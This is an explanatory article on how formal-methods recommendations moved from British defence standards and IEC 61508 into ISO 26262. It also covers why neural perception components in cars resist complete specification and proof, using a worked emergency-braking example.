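# How formal-methods requirements entered automotive AI standards and regulation

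## What formal methods are and how car safety rules work

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for describing what a computer system must do and proving that it does. Safety standards have recommended them for critical software since the 1990s, and ISO 26262, the main international standard for the safety of electronics in cars, extended the recommendation to the car industry in 2011. Carmakers have since adopted neural networks to find pedestrians and lane markings in camera images. These networks learn their tasks from examples. A proof needs a complete and exact description of the right answer, and for many such tasks nobody can write one. Standards bodies, lawmakers and publicly funded research projects have tried several ways to work around this problem.

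### A braking rule and its proof

A specification is a statement of what a system must and must not do, against which engineers can check it. One line in the specification of an automatic emergency brake might be: when the obstacle signal comes on, the program must issue a brake command within 100 milliseconds. In plain English this leaves some doubt. The clock might start when the sensor sends the signal or when the program reads it, and a reader might take the 100 milliseconds for an average. A formal specification uses a language with exact mathematical meaning, such as logic or inequalities, so that these doubts cannot arise:

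*For every time t at which the signal comes on, there is a time u, with t ≤ u ≤ t + 100 ms, at which the program issues a brake command.*

The line is exact but incomplete, because a program that brakes all the time satisfies it. The specification also needs a line on what must not happen, for instance that the program issues no brake command unless the signal was on within the preceding 100 ms.

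Suppose the program reads the signal every 60 ms and needs at most 20 ms after a reading to issue a command. In the worst case, the signal comes on just after a reading. The program then detects it 60 ms later and issues the command within another 20 ms, so the delay never exceeds 80 ms. This is a small proof, and it covers every moment at which the signal could come on because it doesn't assume a particular one.

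Formal verification is a mathematical proof, usually produced by software, that a system or a model of it meets a formal specification. Proofs for real programs are long, and *Formal Methods in Industry* (ter Beek, Chapman and colleagues, 2024) describes two families of tools that produce them. A model checker checks every state the modelled system can reach and either confirms that the specification holds or gives a counterexample, with little help from the user. A theorem prover derives the result from axioms, which can require a lot of human guidance but also works for systems with infinitely many states.

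Testing means running the program on chosen cases and comparing the results with the specification. It can show that a faulty run exists but not that none does, as ter Beek and colleagues point out. Suppose that once an hour the braking program also saves a diagnostic log, and that in that cycle the command takes 45 ms instead of 20. The worst delay is now 105 ms, but the program breaks the 100 ms rule only if the signal comes on within 5 ms after the preceding reading. This window is 5 ms in every hour, so a test at a random moment has a 1 in 720,000 chance of finding the fault. If the model includes the log, an attempted proof fails immediately, because 60 + 45 is more than 100.

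Rushby (1993), in *Formal Methods and the Certification of Critical Systems*, a guide for the US aviation authority's certifiers, explained why testing is weaker evidence for software than for physical structures. A wing that holds under two loads will normally hold under the loads in between. Software behavior can change abruptly from one case to the next, so a good result in one is little reason to expect a good result in another. Rushby also explained that certifiers did not assign software a failure rate because a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and nobody can measure a rate that low for a program. The aviation guidelines of the time instead sorted software into levels A to E by how bad the consequences of a failure would be. ISO 26262 has a similar scale, the automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL) A to D, with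 D the strictest.

A runtime monitor is a separate program that checks a system while it operates and can trigger a safe response. For the braking rule, a monitor could start a clock when the signal comes on and apply the brakes itself if no command has followed after 90 ms. A monitor gives no assurance about the system in advance, but it can be short enough to prove correct even when the program it checks is far too large. A formal specification gives the monitor an exact condition to check. Ter Beek and colleagues list runtime monitoring among the industrial uses of formal methods.

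### What the proof assumes

Rushby gave the general shape of a formal claim about a system:

*assumptions imply (design implies requirements)*

In the braking example, the design is the 60 ms cycle and the 20 ms limit. The assumptions are that the processor's timer is accurate and that the signal, once on, stays on until the next reading. If a faulty cable let the signal flash for only 10 ms between two readings, the program would miss it and the proof would not apply.

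The rule covers only how the program responds to the signal. If mud covers the camera and the signal never comes on, the program satisfies the rule without ever issuing a brake command, even if the car hits an obstacle. To conclude that the car brakes for obstacles, engineers must add at least two assumptions that the proof does not support: that the sensor raises the signal early enough for every obstacle, and that the brakes respond to the command.

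Rushby suggested reading "proof" as "logical calculation", because a calculation can mislead in familiar ways. Someone can make a mistake in it. The model can differ from the real system, as it would if the engineers forgot the hourly log. Or the requirement can be wrong. At 130 km/h a car travels 3.6 metres in 100 ms, which may be too far. In engineering, verification means checking a system against its specification, and validation means checking that the specification is the right one. Formal methods are very strong at verification. They help with validation only indirectly, by making people write their requirements precisely enough to draw consequences from them.

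### Components that learn from data

A neural component is a part of a vehicle's software whose behaviour comes from a trained neural network. The network is a very long formula that takes the brightness values of a camera image, multiplies and adds them in many layers using millions of adjustable numbers called weights, and produces an output such as a score for "pedestrian". Engineers choose the shape of the formula but not the weights. A training program repeatedly runs labelled images through the formula, measures the error and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. After training, no line of code describes what a pedestrian looks like. In *Verification of the learned model*, guidance on autonomous vehicles, Khlaaf and Ryan state that the design of such a system determines how it learns, but not what it will learn.

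If the obstacle signal comes from a network like this, the 80 ms proof still holds, but its assumption about the sensor is now the difficult part. To prove that the signal comes on whenever there is an obstacle, engineers would first have to define "obstacle" in terms of pixels. Khlaaf and Ryan judge that the specifications of perception systems are not well suited to provable constraints.

Ordinary checking still works on the code around the network. Khlaaf and Ryan ran a commercial bug-finding tool on the source code of YOLO, a widely used network for recognising objects in images. The tool found memory leaks, possible divisions by zero in the training code and unchecked operations that could load wrong but plausible-looking weights. These faults are worth fixing, but YOLO could still overlook a cyclist even after they were fixed. For some of the faults, Khlaaf and Ryan suggest a simple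 runtime monitor that would put the vehicle into a safe state if YOLO stopped running.

### Safety cases

A proof covers only part of what makes a car safe, so engineers need to combine it with other evidence, which they do in a safety case. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) gives the usual definition of a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. The idea came out of industrial disasters. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) names the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988.

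For the emergency brake, the top claim might be that the car is acceptably safe on dry motorways in daylight. A list of such conditions, including roads, weather and speeds, is called the car's operational design domain. The top claim rests on a second claim, that the car brakes in time for obstacles, which in turn rests on three more about the sensor, the program and the brakes. The 80 ms proof is evidence for the claim about the program. Evidence about the sensor has to come from test drives and recorded images, and evidence about the brakes from track measurements. The argument is the explanation of why all this evidence together is enough. Unlike a proof, it is not conclusive, so an assessor has to judge it. A safety case can be good without containing any formal proof.

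Regulators have adopted the safety case. In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the earlier draft, calls the safety case the draft's "center of gravity".

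### Standards, regulations and research reports

Three kinds of document shape car safety, and they differ in who has to obey them.

Voluntary standards come from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the American organisation UL. In its regulation on standardisation the European Union (2024) defines a standard as a technical specification with which compliance "is not compulsory". An example is ISO 21448, often called SOTIF, short for safety of the intended functionality. ISO (2022) describes its subject as hazards from functional insufficiencies, that is, weaknesses of specification or performance that can cause harm although nothing has broken. An overlooked cyclist would be a case. ISO 21448 is a full International Standard, but ISO also publishes documents of lesser standing, with labels that matter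 later in this history:

- A Technical Specification (TS) covers work that is still developing, or on which the members cannot yet agree. ISO publishes it for immediate use and comment, and it may later become an International Standard.
- A Technical Report (TR) contains information, such as survey data or an account of the state of the art, and sets no requirements.
- A Publicly Available Specification (PAS) answers an urgent need in the market, on the strength of a consensus in a working group or an outside organisation. It lasts six years at most, after which ISO must convert it or withdraw it. ISO/PAS 8800, on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, dates from 2024, so its time runs out in 2030.

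European Union law requires a new model to have type approval, which is an authority's certification that a type of vehicle meets the legal and technical requirements (European Union, 2021). According to VDA, the German car industry's association, technical services check the data for a new type, and since a recent reform the member states must also spot-check vehicles already on the market. Many of the requirements come from UN regulations, which the EU adopts either as conditions for approval or as alternatives to EU law (European Commission, 2025).

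The United States has no type approval. Under the U.S. Code's *Certification of compliance* (2020), manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and must use reasonable care in doing so. Despite their name, these standards are law, and the U.S. Code forbids the sale of a vehicle that does not comply with them. The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, defends self-certification in its *Recommended Best Practices for Importers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment* as cheaper and faster than government testing before sale. The agency does test vehicles, under a compliance programme that it says has run since 1968, but it neither certifies nor approves them. This matters in practice for formal methods because a European manufacturer has to convince an outside body before the first sale, while an American one may never have to show its reasoning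 to anybody unless something goes wrong.

Research deliverables are the reports, software and data that a project must give its funder, often the European Union, and they are not binding on anyone. (Confusingly, ISO also calls its own publications deliverables.) A research deliverable can describe a method years before any standard does, and some of the people who wrote it may sit on the committees that write the standards. But the method is only a proposal at that stage, and its appearance in a deliverable is no evidence that any carmaker uses it.

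A voluntary standard can still be hard to refuse because of contracts and liability. The UK Ministry of Defence's safety management standard, *DEF STAN 00-56 (PART 1)/4*, is solely for the ministry and its contractors to use in carrying out the ministry's contracts, and a carmaker can likewise write ISO 26262 into a supplier's contract. SEMA, a trade association for the American car parts business, warns that a company whose product falls short of an applicable industry standard may risk product liability claims. The trade magazine ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International observes that no law directly obliges anyone to follow ISO 26262, yet the industry treats it as the state of the art, which makes it an obvious yardstick after an accident.

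The law can also name a standard without making it mandatory, as the UN regulation on automated lane keeping does with ISO 26262, according to the same magazine. Sometimes the link is looser. The Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority, says in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that the requirements of the UN's binding cybersecurity regulation closely match those of a voluntary ISO standard. A manufacturer that follows the standard has therefore done much of the work needed for approval.

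### Three promises

Anyone who recommends formal methods for a car's software makes three promises. All three are fairly easy to keep for the braking program, but each becomes doubtful for neural components, for a different reason.

1. Engineers can specify the task completely. For the braking program two lines came close. For a network that has to recognise pedestrians, the specification would have to cover every posture, costume and kind of weather.
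2. Engineers can prove that the component meets the specification. The braking program allows this because its behaviour follows from a short design. A network is an exact formula too, so a proof is possible in principle, but the formula has millions of terms and nobody chose them with a proof in mind.
3. An assessor can rely on the proof. Rushby pointed out that a computer can check a formal proof mechanically, and that its assumptions lie in the open for others to examine. The assessor must still decide whether those assumptions hold on the road, which for the braking rule means deciding whether to trust the sensor.

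## Formal methods become a recommendation, 1991 to 2018

### A requirement in British defence

On 5 April 1991 the British Ministry of Defence issued Interim Defence Standard 00-55, which required suppliers to use formal methods on safety-critical software. Geary (1991), in *Safety Management*, an account from inside the ministry, traces the motivation for the standard to a 1986 report that expressed public concern about software in safety-critical applications. When a member of parliament asked in April 1989 whether formal methods would be mandatory, a minister replied that consultation on the draft would settle the matter, according to Hansard (1989), the record of the British Parliament.

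Defence Standard 00-55 required a formal specification of the system's behaviour, formal proofs about both the specification and the code, and checks by an independent team, according to Chapman's *Industrial Experience with SPARK*. Suppliers also had to carry out static analysis, which means examining code without running it, to establish properties such as how much time and memory the program could use. A companion standard, 00-56, gave the procedure for deciding which software was safety-critical. *Requirements for Defence Standard 00–55* (Bradley, 1993) noted that the mandate covered a large and influential part of British industry.

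Much of that industry did not want it. In *The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56*, published in the same year as the interim standards, Tierney (1991) describes the 1989 draft as controversial. Tierney writes that 00-55 became a forum for the "fears and aspirations" of British safety engineers, and that the argument was largely about the place it gave to formal methods. Barroca and McDermid, in *Formal Methods*, noticed that each side was partly arguing against a caricature. Opponents often reported that supporters promised a complete solution, and supporters often reported that opponents called the methods useless.

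Amey (2004), in *Dear Sir, Yours faithfully*, recalled that industry representatives at the launch event queued up to say that the standard could not work and that nobody should even try it, but offered no alternative. Amey attributed this to managers taking advice from their most gifted programmers, whose standing depended on making the existing, imperfect processes work. This is a guess about motives, and Amey was not neutral, since both Amey and Chapman worked for Praxis Critical Systems, whose business was building software with formal methods.

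Praxis showed that a company could work to the standard. In 1996 and 1997 about eight of its engineers built SHOLIS, a shipboard computer that advises the crew whether a helicopter manoeuvre is safe in the current wind and sea. According to Chapman, SHOLIS was the first attempt to meet every requirement of the interim standard. The engineers wrote the specification in Z, a mathematical notation, and the program in SPARK, a restricted version of the programming language Ada that leaves no ambiguity about what a program does.

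To prove that code meets a specification, a tool first breaks the problem into small logical statements called verification conditions. If a line of code adds 1 to a counter that must never exceed 100, for example, the condition is that the counter is at most 99 whenever the program reaches that line. SHOLIS had about 14,000 program statements, and the engineers proved about 9,000 conditions using one shared server. Amey reports that proof removed more errors per hour of work than unit testing did, and that nobody had reported an error from the sea trials or the initial deployment. A few problems surfaced late. One involved a requirement that the system keep running while someone replaced a circuit board. Z cannot express this requirement, so no proof from the Z specification could have covered it.

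A successful project did not guarantee that a company would keep using formal methods. *The Development and Deployment of Formal Methods in the UK* (Jones and Thomas, 2022) describes how IBM's laboratory at Hursley worked with Oxford University for over a decade, using Z to specify parts of a large transaction-processing product. The collaboration won a national award in 1992. When several participants met again in 2011, they found little trace of Z at Hursley.

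### From required proofs to argued safety

The Ministry of Defence's *Requirements for Safety Related Software in Defence Equipment* (1997) replaced the interim version of Def Stan 00-55 and widened its scope from safety-critical to safety-related software. The ministry declared this version obsolete on 29 April 2005 (Jolliffe, 2014, *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55*). According to the catalogue of the standards seller Intertek Inform, the ministry no longer required it for new equipment and kept it only for maintaining equipment already in service.

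Suppliers now had to work to a new issue of 00-56. Hamilton (2005), in *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards*, describes the change as a move away from mandating specific processes. Under this goal-based approach, the supplier chooses the methods and justifies the result in a safety case. Hamilton saw flexibility as the benefit, especially for systems with off-the-shelf components. A supplier who buys a finished component may have neither its source code nor a specification, and so no basis for a formal proof.

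The next issue, the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007), required "compelling evidence" in proportion to the risk. The evidence also had to be diverse, so that an error in one piece would not invalidate the whole argument. The mandatory part never mentions formal methods, so a supplier could offer a proof or other evidence instead.

This freedom left some projects unsure what would be enough. *An Overview of the SoBP for Software*, by Menon, Hawkins and colleagues, summarises guidance that the ministry had commissioned. It notes that 00-56 stated what was required but not how to achieve it, and gives the example of the Chinook Mark 3 helicopter, whose project team had difficulty determining the safety of the engine control and cockpit display software. Jolliffe says that adequate software guidance "proved elusive", while the obsolete 00-55 remained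 one of the most frequently downloaded defence standards. The ministry eventually reissued 00-55 for what it now called programmable elements. GlobalSpec's catalogue dates the reissue to December 2014.

### IEC 61508 grades the methods

While the ministry was drafting 00-55, a working group of the International Electrotechnical Commission was writing a civilian standard for software in industrial safety systems. According to Hansard, a minister told Parliament in April 1989 that defence officials were consulting the group's British representatives so that the two texts would have as much in common as possible. The civilian standard became IEC 61508. Its software part was published in 1998, with a second edition in 2010. How strongly it recommends formal methods depends on the risk.

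IEC 61508 gives each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. It lists techniques for each stage of software development and grades them by level. The grades below are the same in both editions.

| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-formal methods for specifying requirements | recommended | recommended | highly recommended | highly recommended |
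| Formal methods for specifying requirements | no recommendation | recommended | recommended | highly recommended |
| Formal proof during verification | no recommendation | recommended | recommended | highly recommended |

A developer who omits a highly recommended technique has to give a reason during safety planning and agree it with the assessor. But for the requirements specification, IEC 61508 lists semi-formal and formal methods as alternatives, and one of them is enough. A developer can therefore comply without a formal specification, even at SIL 4.

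The tables also leave open what counts as a formal method. In *The Use of Formal Methods*, a chapter on improving IEC 61508, Ladkin compares the "formal methods" entry with the one for reliability block diagrams, a specific way of calculating a system's reliability from the reliability of its parts. "Formal methods" covers a whole class of techniques, so a developer who claims to have used them has given very little information.

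Ladkin tests the term "formal methods" on some cases. If an experienced engineer uses a theorem prover to show that a design meets its requirements, most people would agree that the company has used formal methods. If a summer intern does the same exercise for course credit, the claim seems less convincing. Most experts would not accept a design drawn in UML, a diagram language without a precise meaning, as formal. But if a team generates its program automatically from UML diagrams, the generator gives each diagram an exact meaning, so the team may have used formal methods.

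None of these claims would show whether the software is good, because the intern may have written down the wrong requirements, somebody may have changed the design after the proof, or the compiler may have introduced a fault. Ladkin complains more generally that the standard mostly regulates how people develop software, although nobody has reliably shown that a given process produces a good product.

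Chapman describes a project that supports this. The developers of a SIL 4 control system chose SPARK to satisfy their regulations, but they generated ordinary Ada code from diagrams and planned to convert it to SPARK after testing. The generated code broke SPARK's rules, the late changes slowed the project, and the integrated system did not meet its requirements.

Ladkin proposed asking developers for results instead. He and a group of well-known software engineers listed 26 tasks for which industrially mature methods exist, such as proving that source code fulfils a design or calculating a program's longest possible running time. For each task, an assessor can ask whether the developer did it and can show the result. Ladkin also proposed that safety standards require developers to demonstrate that the design fulfils the requirements, the source code fulfils the design, and the machine code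 fulfils the source code.

The chain would begin with a requirements specification that is consistent and relatively complete. Relative completeness means that the specification rules out every dangerous behaviour its vocabulary can express. The emergency braking rule's vocabulary covers only signals and commands, so a relatively complete version would have to address late, missing and needless brake commands, but not mud on the camera.

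### What ISO 26262 kept

ISO 26262 adapted IEC 61508 to cars in 2011 and kept its graded tables. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, counted 83 methods in the part on software. Each has a mark for each automotive safety integrity level: ++ for highly recommended, + for recommended and o for no recommendation for or against. These are some of the marks in the second edition, from 2018:

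| Method | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | o | o | + | + |
| Formal notations | + | + | + | + |
| Semi-formal notations | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Inspection of the code | + | ++ | ++ | ++ |

ISO 26262 never gives formal verification its highest recommendation, while IEC 61508 gives formal proof its highest at SIL 4. This is not necessarily a retreat, because the two scales have no official conversion and engineers usually compare ASIL D with SIL 3, where IEC 61508 also only recommends formal proof. On that comparison, the automotive standard is weaker mainly in the middle of the scale, since IEC 61508 recommends formal proof at SIL 2 but ISO 26262 makes no recommendation at ASIL B.

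The first edition, from 2011, gave formal verification the same marks as the 2018 edition. Its table for checking a software architecture, as cited by AbsInt, which sells static analysis tools, recommends formal verification only at ASIL C and D. The editions differ on semi-formal notations, which the 2011 text highly recommended from ASIL B upwards and the 2018 text only from ASIL C.

The typical semi-formal notation in the car industry is Simulink. A Simulink model is a diagram in which blocks stand for calculations and lines carry values between them, and engineers can simulate it and generate C code from it. As in Ladkin's UML case, a mathematician can give much of the diagram an exact meaning, but the engineers who draw it do not need to know that meaning or prove anything from it.

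The tables in ISO 26262 list most methods as lettered options under a single number, such as 1a, 1b and 1c. The developer must apply an appropriate combination of these, should prefer the methods with the higher mark, and must give a rationale for the choice. The combination may include methods that are not in the table. In practice, engineers tend to treat "++" as a requirement. Salay and Czarnecki, for example, write that an ASIL D item would "require" a certain kind of redundancy that the table marks only as highly recommended. A "+" carries less weight, and a developer with enough "++" methods can omit methods marked "+".

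### An ASIL D program without a proof

Suppose the emergency braking program is a single software unit at ASIL D. The 2018 edition lists fourteen methods for verifying a unit and highly recommends ten of them at this level. The developer decides to use all ten.

The engineers draw the program as a Simulink model and check its behaviour in simulation, which they count as semi-formal verification. Colleagues who did not write the code inspect it line by line. Tools search it for suspicious constructions and trace how control and data flow through it. The engineers then derive tests from the requirements, test the unit's interfaces, inject faults such as a corrupted signal, and run the model and the code on the same inputs to compare the outputs. They also evaluate how much memory and processor time the unit uses.

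Three of the remaining methods are only recommended: pair programming, formal verification and analysis by abstract interpretation. Walk-throughs, an informal kind of review, have no recommendation at ASIL D. The developer skips all four and writes in the rationale that the chosen combination includes every highly recommended method and covers the design, the code and the running program. An assessor would find it hard to object based on the table.

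Suppose the program has the fault described earlier, the hourly diagnostic log that can make it break the 100 ms rule. The tests will almost certainly miss it. The evaluation of processor time might catch it, depending on the engineers' method. If they calculate a bound that covers every path through the code, the bound will include the log's 45 ms. But if they restart the program for each test and measure for ten minutes, the log never runs and they record 20 ms. Both methods can pass as an evaluation of processor time, so the assessor would have to ask which one the engineers used.

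### Formal tools under other names

Abstract interpretation is the formal technique with the clearest place in ordinary car software. A tool of this kind runs through the program once with ranges instead of single values. If a sensor reading *v* can be anything from 0 to 255, the tool calculates that *v* + 1 lies between 1 and 256. This proves, for all 256 readings at once, that dividing by *v* + 1 never divides by zero.

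A sound tool never overlooks a real error of the kind it checks for, but it can raise false alarms. If the program stores *v* + 1 as *w* and later divides by *v* − *w*, the divisor is always −1. A simple tool that tracks only the ranges of *v* and *w* calculates that *v* − *w* lies between −256 and 254. Because that range includes zero, the tool reports a possible error, and an engineer then has to examine the warning or use a more precise tool.

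These tools avoid the hardest part of formal methods, which is writing the specification. Proving that a program never divides by zero or reads outside its memory does not require a definition of good braking, because the same rules apply to every program in the language. The SHOLIS engineers had already divided their work this way, proving all of the software free of such run-time errors but only the safety-critical code correct against its Z specification.

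ISO 26262 lists abstract interpretation separately from formal verification. The 2011 edition called it semantic code analysis. The 2018 edition calls it abstract interpretation and recommends it at all four levels, including A and B, where the standard makes no recommendation about formal verification. AbsInt, which sells the abstract interpretation tool Astrée, argues that sound static analysers count as formal methods. By that definition, a carmaker can use formal methods on every program it ships without proving, for example, that a brake command arrives on time.

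AbsInt also sells tools that calculate a program's longest running time and largest memory use, and it points out that ISO 26262 requires an upper estimate of both. This is a vendor's case for its products, and it includes no figures on how many carmakers use them or on how much of their code. The better-documented results come from aircraft. Chapman reports that Lockheed wrote most of the core software for the C130J transport plane's mission computer in SPARK, applied only the most basic analysis, and saved 80% of the budget for one expensive kind of testing. Proofs came later, for the British customer. Chapman credits Lockheed's mature processes and formal requirements with part of the saving. On the same project, engineers spent about 30 working days on a test rig without finding an error that the SPARK tool then located with about an hour of work.

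Hardware designers adopted model checking, which finds errors that simulation misses. Amey describes a communications chip at Bell Labs in Spain that its designers considered almost finished after extensive simulation. The company's verification team offered to run a model checker on it and quickly found an error that would at least have slowed transmission and more likely have lost data. The team used the checker to help correct the error and confirm the fix, and the site made model checking part of its standard design process. Amey also names Intel as a committed user, whose programme aimed mainly to prove designs correct and only secondarily to find bugs. Carmakers buy their processors from the same wider industry, but neither example involves a car chip, so they are weak evidence of how often car-chip makers use such methods.

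## Neural networks meet ISO 26262, 2010 to 2018

Neither IEC 61508 nor ISO 26262 gave engineers much guidance on software that learns, though the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 does grade artificial intelligence as a technique. According to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, the standard makes no recommendation either way at SIL 1 and marks AI "not recommended" at SIL 2 to 4. A developer can still use a technique with that mark by agreeing the reasons with the assessor.

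The entry, whose full name is "artificial intelligence – fault correction", covers only programs that supervise a system and choose a response when something goes wrong, though the post treats it as advice on AI in general. A network that finds pedestrians in camera images does a different job, so on a literal reading IEC 61508 gave no advice about it. KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, an article by two German experts on workplace safety, similarly concludes that IEC 61508 contains no usable information on AI and that the revision then under way was not going to add any.

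The engineer who wrote the Analog Devices post found no mention of AI in ISO 26262 either. The engineer reasoned that carmakers would, in theory, have to fall back on IEC 61508, but observed that they already seemed to be using AI widely.

### A gap in the V-model

Developers who follow ISO 26262 work through a sequence called the V-model. Down the left side of the V, they turn safety goals into system requirements, then software requirements, a design and finally code. Each level is the specification for the level below. Up the right side, they test the code against the design, the assembled software against its requirements, and the whole system against the safety goals. The sequence gives assurance only if each level fully specifies what the next one has to do.

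In 2012, within about a year of the first edition, Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues argued in *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems* that driver assistance breaks this chain. The six engineers worked for TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, and the car supplier Bosch, so together they knew the standard both as assessors and as a supplier whose products are assessed.

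Their argument begins with safety goals, at the top of the V model. A safety goal might be that the emergency brake never activates unintentionally. Nobody can verify this until "unintentionally" has a technical meaning, such as braking when the system has detected no obstacle. Engineers rely on assumptions about how the world works to define that meaning. For antilock brakes, these assumptions come from physics and are complete enough to support a full specification.

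Other assumptions leave out something important. Airbag designers commonly define an accident as an acceleration above some threshold. Spanfelner and colleagues describe a case that Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided in 2009, in which a pothole produced such an acceleration and set off an airbag, which led to an accident. The airbag's program correctly implemented a complete specification, so a formal proof would have succeeded without preventing the airbag from firing.

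Recognition tasks pose a greater problem because they have no complete set of assumptions to start from. Engineers have samples, perhaps thousands of hours of labelled driving, and a general formula whose numbers they adjust until it fits the samples. A formula can fit the samples and still be wrong elsewhere. For example, a straight line may closely fit points from a short stretch of a sine wave, but no choice of numbers will make it match the whole wave. There is also no specification of the right answer for scenes outside the samples.

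The software team therefore receives a generic task, to implement a certain kind of network and a training algorithm. It can verify that work thoroughly and show, in the paper's words, that "neurons behave like neurons". But the safety goal enters the network only through the training samples, so no test of the untrained parts can show that the network will meet it. Spanfelner and colleagues conclude that conventional verification, including formal proof, becomes "largely ineffective with respect to safety goals".

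They illustrate the problem with an emergency brake that relies on radar. The radar may mistake a drink can or a manhole cover for a car, and a needless emergency stop endangers the traffic behind. Prediction is also a problem, because calculations based on physics alone can establish that a collision is unavoidable only a few hundred milliseconds before it happens. To be useful, the brake must act earlier, which requires assumptions about tyres, reaction times and what the other driver will do, and some of these will sometimes be false.

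Since the errors are unavoidable, the paper proposes measuring them. ISO 26262 already allows random hardware failures if they are rare enough, and recognition errors could have a similar limit. Engineers would list the conditions that disturb a sensor, test combinations of them, estimate how often the car would violate its safety goal, and compare the estimate with an accepted rate. They would keep monitoring after the cars were on sale. Nobody can evaluate a recognition algorithm in general, and the paper calls a rigorous proof "obviously impossible", so an outside assessor would examine the testing process.

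This is a reasonable solution, but it gives up what made formal methods attractive. Rushby explained in 1993 that testing cannot establish the very low failure rates aviation requires, and the same problem applies to any car function that must almost never fail. Spanfelner and colleagues also let the manufacturer decide, at least at first, what failure rate is acceptable.

### How much of "pedestrian" engineers can write down

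In *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki of the University of Waterloo in Canada took up the argument with a sharper example. They asked what the specification for recognising a pedestrian is, and their answer shows that engineers can write down more of it than the 2012 paper might suggest.

Developers can write the high-level requirement, "identify pedestrians", and trace it to the hazard of hitting one. They can also specify what the training data must include, such as particular postures, distances and lighting conditions, and check the collected images against those requirements. But they lack a rule that decides whether any given image shows a pedestrian, which a proof of correct recognition would need. More effort may not produce one. Salay and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that rules capture such categories only in part and that examples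 are needed for the rest.

A partial specification is still possible. Salay and colleagues suggest the rule that a pedestrian is less than nine feet (2.7 metres) tall. In their longer report of 2018, Salay and Czarnecki lower the limit to eight feet and set out the logic. The height rule is a necessary condition:

*If the network reports a pedestrian, the object is less than eight feet tall.*

Engineers can use the rule to filter training data, guide training, or check the trained network. They can also use it in a runtime monitor that rejects any detected pedestrian the size of a lamp post. But the rule catches only false alarms, not missed pedestrians, so a network that never reports a pedestrian satisfies it.

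To catch missed pedestrians, engineers need a sufficient condition for being a pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki try the condition that any upright object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected, is a pedestrian. They can easily write this in formal logic, but it doesn't help much, because "leg" and "torso" are as hard to define in pixels as "pedestrian". They call this the grounding problem. The height rule has a milder form of it, since a program must determine where an object ends and how far away it is before it can calculate the object's height.

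One kind of partial specification avoids the problem. An invariant is a change to the input that must not affect the answer. If *F* is the network, *I* an image and *g* the operation that moves the image's content one pixel to the right, the requirement is:

*F(g(I)) = F(I) for every image I*

This requirement is exact, covers every possible image, and is stated only in terms of pixels. However, it requires consistency rather than correctness, so a network that overlooks a cyclist both before and after the shift complies. More complex changes, such as falling snow, are harder to specify. Snow should not affect the answer either, but stating this exactly requires defining an operation that adds snow to an image. Salay and Czarnecki suggest using a trained image-generating network for this, which would make the specification itself depend on a neural network.

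Salay and Czarnecki also propose checking, before any training starts, whether engineers can specify a safety requirement completely. If they can, they should program the component instead of training it. Sometimes a stricter, clearer requirement can replace a vague one. Salay and Czarnecki say that "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" has no complete specification but "detect obstacles within 10 metres" does, and a car that avoids all obstacles also avoids pedestrians. They concede that this fails when a car cannot avoid hitting one of two obstacles and must know which is the person. The example of the drink can on the road suggests that it fails more often than that. A car that brakes hard for every object endangers the traffic behind it, but to ignore harmless objects it must again classify what it detects.

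### Which techniques carry over

Salay and colleagues went through all ten parts of the 2011 edition, looking for places where a learned component needs different treatment from ordinary software. They found five and made a recommendation on each:

- ISO 26262 counted only hazards that come from a malfunction. A driver who stops watching the road because the steering assistance seems cleverer than it is may crash although nothing has malfunctioned. The definition of a hazard should include such cases.
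- Learned components have faults of their own, such as a bad training set or an unsuitable network layout, though the resulting failure is the familiar one of a wrong output. Developers should have to use fault-finding tools made for machine learning.
- A training set is always incomplete and cannot replace a specification. The standard should set different requirements for tasks that engineers can specify and tasks that they cannot. At high ASILs it should also require safeguards such as redundant recognisers, since better data alone is unlikely to bring the error rate low enough.
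- Developers should use learning only inside single components. An assessor understands a large system by examining its parts, but the internal structure of a trained network can change arbitrarily when engineers retrain it on slightly different data. This advice excludes end-to-end networks, which steer directly from camera images.
- Many of the listed software techniques make sense only for written code. The standard should state what each technique is for, and let developers choose a mature method that serves the purpose.

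For the last finding, Salay and colleagues counted 75 techniques in the software part of the 2011 edition, of which 34 apply to single units and the rest to the architecture. They judged whether each of the 34 works for a learned component as it stands, works after adaptation, or does not apply. About 40% do not apply. The ban on using one variable name for several purposes, for example, has no counterpart in a network. A walk-through needs adapting because reviewers cannot follow a network's reasoning step by step. Fault injection works because engineers can cut connections or change weights at random and observe the result.

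The 40% figure is three researchers' judgement, and it gives a naming rule the same weight as a proof. It is a fair measure of how closely the tables depend on conventional code, but it poorly reflects how much safety a carmaker loses by using a neural network. According to the paper, the highly recommended techniques that carry over unchanged also belong mostly to the lower ASILs, where the risk is smaller.

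The advice to state a technique's purpose resembles an earlier change at Britain's defence ministry, which replaced prescribed methods with goals. Some of its project teams then struggled to tell what evidence would be enough. Salay and colleagues would replace the rule about variable names with a requirement for "accepted clarity increasing" techniques. An assessor can check the naming rule in minutes, but to check the new requirement, somebody must first establish what makes a network clear and which techniques the profession accepts.

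The 2018 report counts highly recommended methods double and averages over the four ASILs. It then calculates what share of the methods remain usable when engineers have no specification, and what share remain usable when people cannot interpret how the component works.

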